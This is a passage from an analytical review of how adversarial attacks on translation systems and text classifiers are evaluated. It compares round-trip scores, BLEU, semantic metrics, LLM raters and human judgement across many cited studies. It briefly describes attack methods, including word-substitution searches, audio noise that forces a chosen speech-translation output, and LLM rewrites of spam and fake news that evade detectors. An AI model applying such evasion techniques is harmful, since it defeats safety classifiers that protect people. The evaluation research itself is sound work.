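The problem also exists in the Chinese-to-English direction that Zhang and colleagues tested. Chinese has separate words for an elder brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟), while English normally uses "brother" for both. If an attacker replaces one with the other, the backward model may well restore the original word, even though the victim model translated the replacement correctly.

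A translation can contain all the relevant information and still be ambiguous in form. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that Somers considered quite acceptable. The Italian began with *Selezioni*, which is the polite form of "select" but also the plural noun "selections". The sentence came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page."

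### Why BLEU cannot tell a reversal from a paraphrase

If x′ is "John Biden just lost the election", as before, one possible reconstruction reverses the result and another is close to a paraphrase.

| Reconstruction | Words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Biden just won the election | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 |
| John Biden recently lost the election | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 |

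Without smoothing, both score zero. One common smoothing method counts the missing runs of four as half a match, so 0/3 becomes 1/6:

BLEU = (5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4 × 1/6)^¼ = 0.38

Both reconstructions have six words, so there is no brevity penalty, and both score 38. Other smoothing methods that use only the counts and lengths also give a tie. The original sentence x is the same in both cases, so the adversarial effect is too. No threshold can therefore accept one as an attack and reject the other.

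The scores tie because the changed words are third and fourth in a six-word sentence, equally far from the nearest end. BLEU depends on where a changed word is, not on what it means. "John Biden just lost the lawsuit" describes a different event, yet it scores 76, twice as high as the version with "recently", because the changed word is at the end and breaks fewer runs of matching words.

chrF doesn't solve the problem. It gives 75 to the reversal and 73 to the near-paraphrase, mainly because "recently" is a long word and adds more characters that don't match.

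### What a score based on meaning would repair

A semantic similarity score tries to compare meanings instead of matching words. Even an ideal one, as good as a careful human reader, would get only some of these cases right:

| What came back | Ideal comparison of x′ with x̂′ | Is this the right verdict on the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Automobile" as "car" | Same | Yes |
| *Jiullet* as *juillet* | Same | Yes |
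| "Lost" as "won", after the victim wrote "won" | Different | Yes |
| "Bat" as "bat", after the victim chose the animal | Same | No, the translation is wrong |
| "Toes" as "teeth", after a correct translation | Different | No, the translation is right |
| "She" as "he", from a language with one pronoun | Different | No, the translation is right |

So a good semantic score would remove the false alarms caused by harmless changes in wording or spelling, and would distinguish "won" from "recently". But it can't detect an error when the reconstruction is identical to x′, because any sensible similarity score gives two identical sentences the maximum score. Detecting the mistranslation of "bat" requires a person or another system to check the Chinese translation.

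A more precise comparison does not help with the last two rows. The reconstruction does contain the wrong word, either because of the backward model, as in the cases that Lai and colleagues tried to filter out, or because the target language doesn't mark the difference. A score that ignored the difference between "he" and "she" would avoid the false alarm about the doctor, but it would also miss real pronoun errors in languages that have both words. Preventing the attacker from making edits that the target language doesn't normally express would be safer.

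Real semantic scores are also far from ideal. Cao and colleagues tried SBERT, the sentence-vector score mentioned earlier, on pairs of sentences with opposite meanings. It gave a usefully low similarity of 40% to a pair that differed in "include" and "exclude". But it gave 93% to a pair that differed in "at least" and "at most", so most thresholds would treat these as equivalent. Quantities or logical relations like these appeared in 17% of the 3.8 million sentences that Cao and colleagues collected from news, parliamentary debates and other sources.

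At its best threshold, SBERT correctly classified 56% of Cao and colleagues' 500 round-trip translations as right or wrong, and BLEU 53%. Labeling all of them wrong would also have scored 53%, because 265 were wrong. Cao and colleagues' own method, which converts sentences into formal patterns and compares the patterns, reached 60%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SBERT as a test of translation fidelity, because it counts the 148 slips between singular and plural as errors. Still, it gives little reason to think that replacing BLEU with SBERT would be enough for sentences of this kind.

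### Attacks that stop working after a round trip

Bhandari and Chen studied attacks on a text classifier rather than a translator. The classifier, based on the language model BERT, labelled reviews as positive or negative. They ran six existing attacks on a sample of 1,000 film reviews. Each attack changed words or letters until the classifier gave the wrong label. They then used the open Opus-MT translation models to translate the altered reviews into French, German and Spanish and back, and gave the results to the same classifier.

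On average, over 66% of the adversarial examples stopped working after a round trip through at least one of the three languages. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, was affected most, and BAE, which chooses replacements with a masked language model, was affected least. The effect of a single language is smaller than the 66% figure suggests, because each example had three chances to fail. In a separate test, about half of TextFooler's examples still worked after a round trip through any one language.

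One review praised a film as "Exceptionally well acted by Diane Lane and Richard Gere". TextFooler changed "well" to "opportune", and the classifier labelled the review negative. After the round trip, the phrase read "exceptionally timely performed by Diane Lane and Richard Gere", and the classifier labelled the review positive again.

The round trip didn't restore "well". It roughly kept the meaning of the attacker's odd word but changed the wording, which the attack had apparently depended on. BLEU between the attacked sentence and its reconstruction is 61, and much of the loss comes from replacing "opportune" with "timely" and "acted" with "performed". If we were testing the translator, neither change would be good evidence of a mistranslation.

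Translation tends to replace unusual wording with more ordinary wording, which affects the criterion of Zhang and colleagues. A round trip is likely to change an x′ with several odd substitutions more than an ordinary x. The adversarial effect therefore partly measures how unusual the attacker's sentence is, even when the victim translates it correctly.

The 66% is weaker evidence of this smoothing than it may seem. Bhandari and Chen don't report how often the same round trips changed the classifier's label for unaltered reviews. Such attacks also usually stop as soon as the label changes, so many of the attacked reviews may be borderline cases that any rewording could return to their original label. Putting the original reviews through the same round trips, and paraphrasing the attacked ones without translation, would show how much of the effect comes from each cause.

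Translation doesn't remove every perturbation, either. Bhandari and Chen changed three of the attacks to keep only substitutions that still fooled the classifier after a round trip. The new versions succeeded 60% to 75% as often as the originals. Their examples were guaranteed to survive in the languages used to select them, so a more informative test was to select with two languages and try the third. About 71% of the examples survived, compared with 51% for ordinary TextFooler. In the review of the Diane Lane film, the new attack used "better" instead of "opportune", and "better" came back unchanged.

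The search that Zhang and colleagues used keeps the substitutions that the round trip changes most, so it will favour words like "opportune" over words like "better", whether or not the victim model translated them correctly.

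## How well do round-trip scores agree with human judgement?

To find out how often a round trip hides or invents errors, researchers can compare round-trip scores with human ratings of the forward translation. Published results range from no agreement to almost perfect agreement, mainly because the studies measured different things. The strongest agreement comes from ranking whole translation systems, which is much easier than judging a single altered sentence.

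### Was the problem copying or BLEU?

In an influential study, Somers found essentially no correlation (−0.04) between BLEU scores for forward translations and BLEU scores for round trips. He tested five free online translators on four texts of about 100 sentences each. Three were translated from French to English: two tourist-office web pages and an extract from European Parliament proceedings. The fourth, also from the proceedings, was translated from English to German. For each of the 20 combinations of translator and text, he scored the forward translation against a human reference and the round trip against the original text.

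A second experiment tested whether a round trip can show which texts a system will translate well. Somers took three harder texts from the first experiment, added three easy ones (*Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, Canadian weather forecasts and tourist phrases), and translated all six with Freetranslation. Forward BLEU was higher for the easy texts, but round-trip scores were similar for all six. The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31, though six texts are too few to conclude much from.

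When Somers replaced BLEU with an F-score, another measure of matching words, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.59. He still thought these were far too low to be useful, but the increase shows how much the result depended on the similarity score.

Nobody rated the translations in either experiment. Somers conceded that he would need human ratings to be sure, since both scores reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense. A weak correlation between two BLEU scores may be caused by a flaw in either one. Moon and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people rated both the round-trip and the one-way translations, and the two sets of ratings correlated positively.

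Zhuo and colleagues attribute the negative results to systems copying unknown words into the output. They trained several statistical systems, the type that preceded neural translation, for six language directions. The correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 when the systems copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 when they dropped them.

This is good evidence that copying can reverse the result, but the near-perfect correlations are less impressive than they look. For German to English, the Pearson correlation was 1.00, while Kendall's tau, which considers only the order of the systems, was 0.20. That combination usually means that one or two systems scored very differently from the others and the round-trip scores were barely useful for ranking the rest. The systems also differed in only one setting, which controlled how many phrases they had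 available, whereas real competitors differ in many more ways.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because Moon and colleagues found that round-trip BLEU sometimes did worse on neural systems than on older ones. They compared round-trip scores with human judgements of systems from two WMT competitions. The 2012 systems were statistical or rule-based, and the 2019 systems were all neural. Google Translate did the backward translation. The table gives correlations for BLEU and for BERTScore, which matches words by vectors that represent their meaning in context rather than by spelling.

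| Direction | Systems | Round-trip BLEU | Round-trip BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 12 older | 0.261 | 0.620 |
| English to Czech | 11 neural | −0.625 | 0.473 |
| English to German | 12 older | 0.523 | 0.765 |
| English to German | 22 neural | 0.797 | 0.951 |
| German to English | 13 older | 0.530 | 0.682 |
| German to English | 16 neural | 0.130 | 0.654 |

With BLEU, agreement was lower for the neural systems in two of the three directions. For English to Czech, the systems people preferred tended to get lower round-trip scores. The two competitions collected human judgements differently, so the older and neural rows aren't strictly comparable. But BERTScore agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did in every row, which suggests the choice of similarity score matters at least as much as the type of translation system.

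One of their examples shows why. The sentence "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" became "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately" after translation into German and back. Its BLEU score was 15, which ranked it 1,947th out of 1,997 sentences. Its SBERT score, which is based on sentence vectors, was 98, which ranked it near the middle, at 1,001st.

### Ranking systems and judging sentences

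Moon and colleagues also tested the scores on single sentences. They compared two systems' translations of the same sentence and checked whether the one people rated higher also got the better round-trip score. Their measure is the share of pairs where the two agree minus the share where they disagree, so 0 means 50% agreement, no better than chance.

The next table shows these values converted into percentages and averaged over seven directions into English and eight out of English. "BLEU with a reference" is the ordinary score, which compares the forward translation with a human one.

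| Score | Correlation with people when ranking systems: into English / out of English | Agreement with people on sentence pairs: into English / out of English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU with a reference | 0.91 / 0.91 | 61% / 68% |
| Round-trip BLEU | 0.60 / 0.22 | 52% / 54% |
| Round-trip BERTScore | 0.79 / 0.65 | 56% / 63% |

The contrast is most striking for English to German, one of the directions that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Round-trip BLEU had a correlation of 0.80 with human judgement when used to rank the 22 systems, but on pairs of sentences translated by those systems, it matched human judgement 50% of the time. For Chinese to English, the main direction in the attack experiments, the figures were 0.83 and 58%.

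The system-level and sentence-level figures are compatible. A system's score averages about 2,000 sentences in the German case, so the effects of a harmless paraphrase in one sentence and a hidden error in another largely cancel out. A single sentence's score has no such averaging. The sentence-level figures are the relevant ones when an evaluator calls a particular x′ adversarial because its reconstruction score fell.

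Scoring an attack is probably even harder. In the sentence test, both translations came from the same source sentence and went back through the same backward system, so if the sentence was easy to paraphrase, both scores fell. But an attack evaluation compares x with x′, which may differ in how predictable they are and how easily a translator can rephrase them.

Even the system-level correlations depend on including some clearly bad systems. When Moon and colleagues removed the weakest systems step by step until only the best few remained, the correlations generally fell towards zero or became negative. This also happened to BLEU with a reference, though more gradually. Agreement was highest for language pairs where human ratings of the systems varied widely.

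Zhuo and colleagues make the strongest case for round trips in ordinary text, but most of their evidence uses automatic scores of the forward translation. When they ran a single multilingual model in 380 language directions, forward and round-trip BLEU had a correlation of 0.78. Some of these languages had hundreds of times more training data than others, so the model would do well in both directions for some pairs and badly in both for others. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that round-trip scores can compare translations of two sentences in the same language.

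In the same experiment, the correlation rose to 0.94 when the round trip started in the target language. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the last step, which translates in the direction they wanted to assess. On news text, they used round-trip scores to rank five systems in each of ten directions. The average correlation was 0.58 when the trip started in the source language and 0.86 when it started in the target language. For Chinese to English, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.50. A test of an altered source sentence has to start with that sentence, so it can't use the round trip that starts in the target language.

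*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) is less favourable to the method. It compared round-trip chrF with ordinary chrF for 30 languages, after discarding translations in the wrong language. The rank correlation was 0.46 for translation out of English and 0.30 for translation into it. The paper concludes that a low round-trip score probably means a bad translation, but a high one may not mean a good one.

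Zhuo and colleagues made one comparison with human ratings, at sentence level. They trained a simple regression to predict the ratings from round-trip scores and tested it on 82,692 Chinese-to-English translations and 65,045 English-to-German ones. They also tested a COMET model for reference-free quality estimation, which is trained to rate a translation using only the source and the output.

| Predictor | Chinese to English | English to German |
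|---|---|---|
| Round-trip BLEU | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Round-trip BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| COMET without a reference | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| COMET plus the round-trip scores | 0.48 | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. The round-trip scores contained some information that COMET lacked, but they improved its predictions only slightly. BERTScore helped a great deal in German but hardly at all in Chinese to English, so using a meaning-based score doesn't reliably solve the problem. Crone, Power and Weldon (2021), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, also concluded that their round-trip method fell short of the best quality estimation, though it might suit some language pairs.

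### Language models as translators

These studies predate the use of large language models as translators. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Its round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B each translated English texts into seven languages and back, with and without a "thinking" mode. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the results with the originals and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The final score for each of the six configurations was the percentage of texts that kept at least 80 points out of 100.

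With six configurations, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of neighbours. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders match that well or better, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But six configurations of three models are a small sample, and Skorobogat and colleagues say they don't treat the correlation as a standalone test.

The users were choosing between chatbot answers in their own language, not rating translations. A model that writes good Korean will probably do well at both chat and round-trip translation. The result supports using round trips to rank models by their general ability in other languages, but it doesn't show that a low score for one sentence means it was translated badly.

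In the outputs, the stronger models often kept an awkward or overly literal translation awkward when translating it back, apparently because they were instructed to translate faithfully. If this is typical, a language model may be a better backward model than the older systems, which sometimes repaired errors.

To test this further, Skorobogat and colleagues built a set of 480 difficult round trips, with idioms, ambiguous words and confusing syntax. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark, and the researchers take this as evidence that hidden errors are no longer much of a problem. This argument is weak, because both rankings come from round trips. If a third of every model's errors disappeared in the round trip, the order could stay the same. Someone would have to read the intermediate translations to measure how many errors disappear.

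In *M-GATE*, Burkert and colleagues ask for the back-translation in a separate request with no context, so the model can't look up the original sentence.

### Finding individual errors

A method that ranks sentences poorly can still catch some serious mistakes. Cao and colleagues found one in Google Translate's Chinese translation of an English sentence about children with COVID-19. In the English, the children's death rate was "30 times less" than that of the middle-aged. In the translation, produced in December 2020, it was 30 times the middle-aged rate.

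Gupta and colleagues' method, which looks for different sentences with identical translations, misses this error. Changing "less" to "more" also changes Google's Chinese translation, so the two translations aren't identical. A round trip can expose the error if the backward model translates the wrong Chinese faithfully.

Cao and colleagues report that their method found 213 mistranslations by Google, against 173 for other similarity scores. They count errors in either direction of the round trip. If the 213 come from the test described earlier, in which the method correctly classified 60% of 500 round trips, we can work out its precision, the share of reported errors that were real. The test had 265 bad round trips and 235 good ones. Of the 300 correct verdicts, 213 would be detected errors and 87 would be good round trips that the method passed. The method would have wrongly reported the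 other 148 good ones, giving a precision of 213/361, or 59%. Reporting all 500 as wrong would have given 53%.

That is a rough estimate, but it suggests a developer would have to check many false reports by hand. The share of reports with an error in the forward translation would be even lower.

People reading the back-translations may do better. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 English sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. For each, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and said how confident they were.

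All the doctors first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw Google's translation of the Chinese back into English, and the other 30 saw a quality label from a reference-free COMET model. Three bilingual doctors had already rated each translation for accuracy and clinical risk.

The group with quality labels made better decisions overall when weighted by confidence, but the group with back-translations was better at catching the errors with higher clinical risk. The quality labels, which came from COMET, marked the meaning as "consistent" for two of the nine translations with at least moderate risk. A doctor reading a back-translation can ignore a clumsy paraphrase but will notice a wrong drug instruction, while BLEU can't distinguish between the two.

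This is encouraging evidence for using back-translation to spot serious failures, but only three of the 28 translations carried a high or life-threatening risk. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose complex sentences and words with several meanings, so the error rate doesn't represent ordinary discharge instructions. But they didn't select sentences that had bad round trips, as an attacker using Zhang and colleagues' criterion would.

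### Do word substitutions keep the meaning?

Even if round-trip scores agreed with human ratings of translation quality, that wouldn't show whether x′ means the same as x. People have to judge that separately, as Michel and colleagues' raters did. Studies of attacks on text classifiers provide more evidence, because those attacks often use the same kind of word substitution.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined automatic scores with human judgements of several attacks. Most of the attacks fooled the classifier, but their language was often unnatural and they did not properly preserve the original label. For example, if an attack turns a positive film review into one that people read as negative, a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

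A larger survey also found that adversarial text often seems unnatural to people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 texts from three datasets, including originals and versions altered by nine different attacks. The participants recognised 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered. They also identified 52.38% of the words that the attacks had changed, which would be very hard to do by guessing.

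Keeping the label is a much weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. If an attack changes "a charming film set in Paris" to "a charming film set in Rome", the review is still positive and a sentiment classifier should give the same answer, but the translation should change. Edits that change the label nearly always change the meaning too, but many others change only the meaning. The share of edits that keep the label is therefore likely to overstate the share that keep the meaning.

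This is a problem for limits based on embedding neighbours, such as the ten-nearest-words rule that Zhang and colleagues used. If substitutions that an algorithm accepts often fail the easier test, we have little reason to assume that they pass the harder one. We can't carry over a failure rate from the classifier studies, because it depends on the candidate words, filters and texts. To find the rate here, someone would have to show x and x′ to readers of Chinese, which needs no translator and wouldn't cost much.

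### What carries over to adversarial sentences

Meaning-based scores probably keep their advantage over BLEU, at least on sentences that an attacker hasn't optimised against them. Moon and colleagues tested the similarity scores on pairs of English sentences that share most of their words but don't always have the same meaning. In one pair, two names are swapped, so "Southport Tower is the first new tower" becomes "Macleod Trail is the first new tower". Among 8,000 pairs, BLEU ranked this one 2,942nd for similarity, while BERTScore ranked it 7,505th, which better reflects the difference in meaning.

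The correlations themselves don't carry over, because an attacker selects sentences for their low scores. Suppose a round-trip test wrongly flags only 2% of faithful translations. For ordinary text, that would be excellent. Now suppose an attacker tries many versions of a sentence, all of which the victim translates faithfully, and keeps the version with the lowest score. If the test's mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of versions:

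| Versions tried | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

For a 20-word sentence, the search of Zhang and colleagues tries 200 versions before it makes its first replacement.

Suppose an attacker tries 50 versions of each of 100 sentences. For 30 sentences, the attacker finds a version that the victim mistranslates, and the test flags it. The victim translates every version of the other 70 faithfully, but by the same arithmetic, the search produces a false alarm for 64% of them, or about 45 sentences. The attacker reports 75 successes, but only 30 of them (40%) are real. Trying one random version of each of the 70 faithfully translated sentences would produce 1.4 false alarms on average.

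The independence assumption makes this example too pessimistic. Versions of one sentence share most of their words, so a backward model that handles one well will probably handle many others well. But a false-alarm rate of 2% is very optimistic for a score that agrees with people on barely more than half of sentence pairs. The true effect could be smaller or larger, and we can't find out which by testing the score on ordinary text.

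Selection also removes most of the variation needed to measure a correlation. The strongest attack of Zhang and colleagues cut reconstruction scores by more than 90%, so most of the remaining scores must be close to zero. A faithful translation whose wording happens to score badly can then get almost the same score as a completely garbled one. This is similar to the fall in correlation when Moon and colleagues kept only the best systems, but the attack keeps only the lowest scores.

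None of these studies compared round-trip scores with human ratings of how faithfully a system translated adversarial sentences. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues report such ratings, and the human study by Michel and colleagues used adversarial inputs but no round trip.

A direct comparison would need two sets of altered sentences, one made by random substitution and one selected by a search for low reconstruction scores. Bilingual readers would judge each translation y′ against x′ without seeing the score or knowing which set it came from. If false alarms were much more common among the selected sentences than among random ones with similar scores, the difference would show how much the search had exploited errors in the measure.

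## What do evaluations use instead in 2025 and 2026, and what do these measures miss?

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for comparing outputs with the original reference, and some still use that comparison. For example, *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* reports the relative decreases of up to 0.64 in BLEU and 0.62 in chrF mentioned earlier, and a similarity of up to 0.881 between original and perturbed sentences.

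The two decreases come from Ali's English-to-Chinese translations, where similarity averaged 0.863, but the similarity of 0.881 comes from English-to-French translations, where BLEU fell by only 0.41. A rival attack, PROTES, lowered BLEU more, by 0.68 on Baidu, but its similarity was only 0.669, so the original reference translation probably fits its sentences less well.

The similarity score is the cosine between two sentence vectors. The attack should stop when this score gets too low, and the threshold in the experiments is 0.94. As written, however, the rule keeps the first sentence at or below the threshold instead of the last one above it, so it limits further edits but doesn't keep the sentence similar. A high score doesn't guarantee similar meaning either, since SBERT's score for "at least" and "at most" was 93%.

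### Comparing the output with the attacker's target

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked speech translation systems. To make the systems output a chosen sentence, such as "Are you insane?", they added faint noise to a recording or generated a piece of music. They compared the output with the chosen sentence using sentence-vector similarity and an entailment score, which estimates whether one sentence follows from the other.

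To set the thresholds, they had ChatGPT write six paraphrases of each target sentence and took the lowest similarity score. "Have you no shame?" scored 0.56 against "Shame on you", while a sentence about a late bus scored 0.05. This is better than picking a round number because it allows for differences in wording. But one odd paraphrase can lower the threshold, and unrelated sentences about buses and coffee are easier to reject than a sentence with the opposite meaning would be.

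The method needs neither a reference nor a backward model, because an output that matches the attacker's target is obviously an error. The speaker didn't say "Are you insane?", and the music contains no words to translate. But the score only measures whether the attacker got the intended output. If the noise turned "two billion" into "two trillion", the translation would be badly wrong, but the attack would still count as a failure.

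### Asking a language model for a rating

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked text classifiers instead of translators, but their check that the meaning is preserved could be used for either. A language model rewrites a spam message or a false news item until the classifier no longer detects it. A language model also rates how similar the rewrite is to the original, from 1 to 10. The rewrite has to score at least 6 when Llama 3 70B is the rater and at least 7 when GPT-4o is. They chose 6 for Llama because it gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, and never used 3, 4 or 5.

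One pair of sentences is a good example of why a rating might beat a vector score. One sentence calls a project a complete success and the other calls it a complete failure. BERTScore gave the pair 0.96 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10. One pair isn't much evidence, but word substitutions produce pairs like this.

Llama rated other rewrites too highly, including some that kept only fragments of the original message. In the fake-news test, some rewrites added fictional scenarios and still scored well. In one printed example, the false claim that a US congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it. These claims differ, so a classifier may be right to treat them differently, and a translator should translate them differently.

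The attack also selects for mistakes by the rater, because the attacking model gets feedback when a rewrite scores too low and tries again, for up to eight rounds. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote the rewrites, rated them and served as the classifier under attack. A rating from a model that took no part in the attack would be more convincing.

### Scoring a translation against its own source

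None of these scores compares y′ with x′. Reference-free quality estimation does, because it rates a translation using only the source and the output. For a perturbed sentence, we can write the score as

q(x′, y′)

where q is a model that can process both languages and has usually learned from human ratings of earlier translations. It needs no backward model because nothing has to return to the source language, and it needs no reference because x′ itself is the standard.

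Scoring the translation directly with q avoids several errors that even an ideal comparison of x′ with x̂′ would make. The wrong Chinese word for "bat" is part of the input to q, so back-translation can't hide it. There is no backward model to change a correctly translated "toes" to "teeth". A good estimator should also accept the Turkish sentence about the tired doctor.

Real estimators may not get these cases right. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026), for example, includes both fluency and preserved meaning in translation quality and covers them with one number. A low score may therefore mean that y′ differs in meaning from x′, or only that it reads badly.

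Human references also deserve less trust than they used to. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined annual translation competitions in which experts had marked errors in both the human references and the systems' outputs. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Experts marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. So the original reference can be a poor standard even for y, before an attacker changes anything.

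### An attack without meaning preservation

In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) used reference-free estimation to evaluate a new kind of attack. They wanted harder test sentences because the best translation systems now get nearly identical scores on standard tests. Their search changes a real English sentence to make it difficult to translate, without having to preserve its meaning.

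A model called Sentinel predicts translation quality from the source sentence alone. The search uses Sentinel's gradients to find promising replacements, adds a score for grammar, and keeps a pool of the best candidates at each step.

One of the two versions, ATO-Direct, replaces one to three whole words and picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives each word or word piece a typical probability of 1 in 70, the perplexity is 70.

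ATO-TwoPhase makes more drastic changes. Its first phase can insert word fragments, and it keeps the sentence that Sentinel predicts will be hardest to translate. Its second phase changes that sentence again to lower its perplexity. In the printed example, the first phase changed "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" to "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase changed this to "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

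Kalikman and colleagues don't score translations of the last sentence against the reference, because the reference is about the Iraq Study Group and the score would be meaningless. Since x′ has nothing to do with x, they also can't claim that a small edit broke the translation, only that the new sentences are harder to translate than the old ones.

They used three models, NLLB, TranslateGemma and Gemini 3 Flash, to translate 200 sentences from English into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic. They evaluated the attack with the reference-free versions of two trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX. They did not use Sentinel, because the search had optimised the Sentinel score and the result would be circular. This choice avoids the main weakness in Zhang and colleagues' ranking of attacks. Thirteen people also rated a smaller sample.

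| Sentences | Sentinel | xCOMET | MetricX | Perplexity | Grammar (people) | Translation (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 69.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 62.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by a language model | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 119.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 68.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

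A lower Sentinel score predicts a worse translation. Kalikman and colleagues rescaled MetricX so that 1 is a perfect translation, as it is for xCOMET. People gave ratings from 1 to 5.

The Sentinel column shows why their refusal mattered. By Sentinel's scores, which the search optimised, ATO-Direct is far more effective than asking a language model to replace two words. Most of this apparent advantage disappears under xCOMET, which the search didn't optimise and which scores both methods at 0.86.

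The new scores aren't fully independent, though, because Sentinel, xCOMET and MetricX were all trained on human ratings of translations. Pombal and colleagues also found that selecting with one trained metric can distort another's scores. Some of the drop from 0.93 to 0.82 may come from biases the metrics share.

### What the human ratings add

Human ratings of translation quality fell from 3.8 ± 0.31 for the originals to 3.4 ± 0.28 for ATO-TwoPhase (95% confidence intervals). If we treat the two averages as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.4 ± 0.42, which just includes zero. The human study therefore suggests that the translations got worse, but it can't establish this by itself.

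Even a rating of 3.4 means that raters found the typical translation of an attacked sentence fairly good. The instructions defined a 3 as mostly accurate and understandable, with minor issues, and a 4 as accurate and fluent.

The drop in xCOMET and the drop in human ratings aren't directly comparable. The xCOMET figures average three translation models over 200 sentences, while people rated only NLLB's translations of 25 sentences. Kalikman and colleagues also give xCOMET scores for each model and language, so we can average the five languages for NLLB alone:

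| Sentences | xCOMET, NLLB only | Human rating of NLLB's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by a language model | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.77 | 3.4 |

Using a language model to replace two words lowered xCOMET scores about as much as ATO-TwoPhase did, but the raters found no damage. Paraphrasing also lowered xCOMET scores, by 0.09, without lowering the ratings. The 25 rated sentences may simply be unrepresentative of the 200. If they are representative, xCOMET scores fell where bilingual readers saw no loss of quality. Publishing xCOMET scores for the 25 sentences would largely settle which explanation is right.

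### Low perplexity and bad grammar

The automatic measures and the raters' scores differ most on the English sentences themselves. For ATO-TwoPhase, perplexity barely changed, from 69.3 to 68.5, which suggests that the new sentences are as natural as the originals. Yet the raters' scores for grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4, and their scores for how likely each text was to appear online fell from 4.4 to 2.8.

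The explanation is probably the same circularity that Kalikman and colleagues avoided with Sentinel. The second phase searches for sentences with low perplexity under one language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and keeps the one with the lowest. A low final perplexity therefore shows that the search worked, but it is much weaker evidence that a person would find the sentence natural.

Perplexity ranks the two attacks in the wrong order. ATO-Direct's sentences have more than three times the perplexity of ATO-TwoPhase's, but the raters found them more grammatical, with a score of 2.9 compared with 2.4 for ATO-TwoPhase.

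The raters didn't agree closely about grammar. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it rose to 0.41 after adjusting for some raters being stricter than others. Small differences are therefore doubtful, but a drop of 1.6 points is far larger than the uncertainty in either average.

On the raters' scale, a grammar score of 2 meant major problems that disrupt the sentence. If x′ is barely English, a bad translation is weak evidence of how the victim model handles text that people write.

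### Unnatural input

One of Kalikman and colleagues' baselines shows how easily nonsense lowers a quality score. They replaced two words of each original with common words chosen at random. Averaging their figures over the same three models and five languages gives an xCOMET score of about 0.75, lower than the 0.82 for ATO-TwoPhase. The random version also scores worse on MetricX, at 0.78 against 0.82.

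Random replacement gets the lowest score, so ranking attacks by lowest score would put it first, as happened with random noise in the comparison by Zou and colleagues. Kalikman and colleagues report no human ratings for these random sentences, so we can't tell how much of the low score comes from bad translations and how much from the estimator scoring sentences unlike its training data.

Some of their printed examples show why the two are hard to separate. In one, ATO-TwoPhase produced a sentence in which certain methods "will not mince to people" who already have diabetes. In NLLB's German translation, the methods are not helpful to these people. Kalikman and colleagues count this as a mistranslation, and "mince" doesn't mean "help", but a human translator might well have assumed an error in the source and written the same thing.

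A literal German translation of the "mince" sentence would be as strange as the English. Because a quality score combines fluency and fidelity in one number, it could rate NLLB's fluent guess above the literal translation. Nobody tested this on the "mince" sentence.

### Omissions

In another example, an attacked text began with a sentence about a girlfriend who laughed as she took a video, followed by one about two employees breaking up a fight. NLLB's Spanish translation contained only the second sentence. This is a clear failure, because the missing sentence was easy to understand. NLLB had translated it correctly before the attack.

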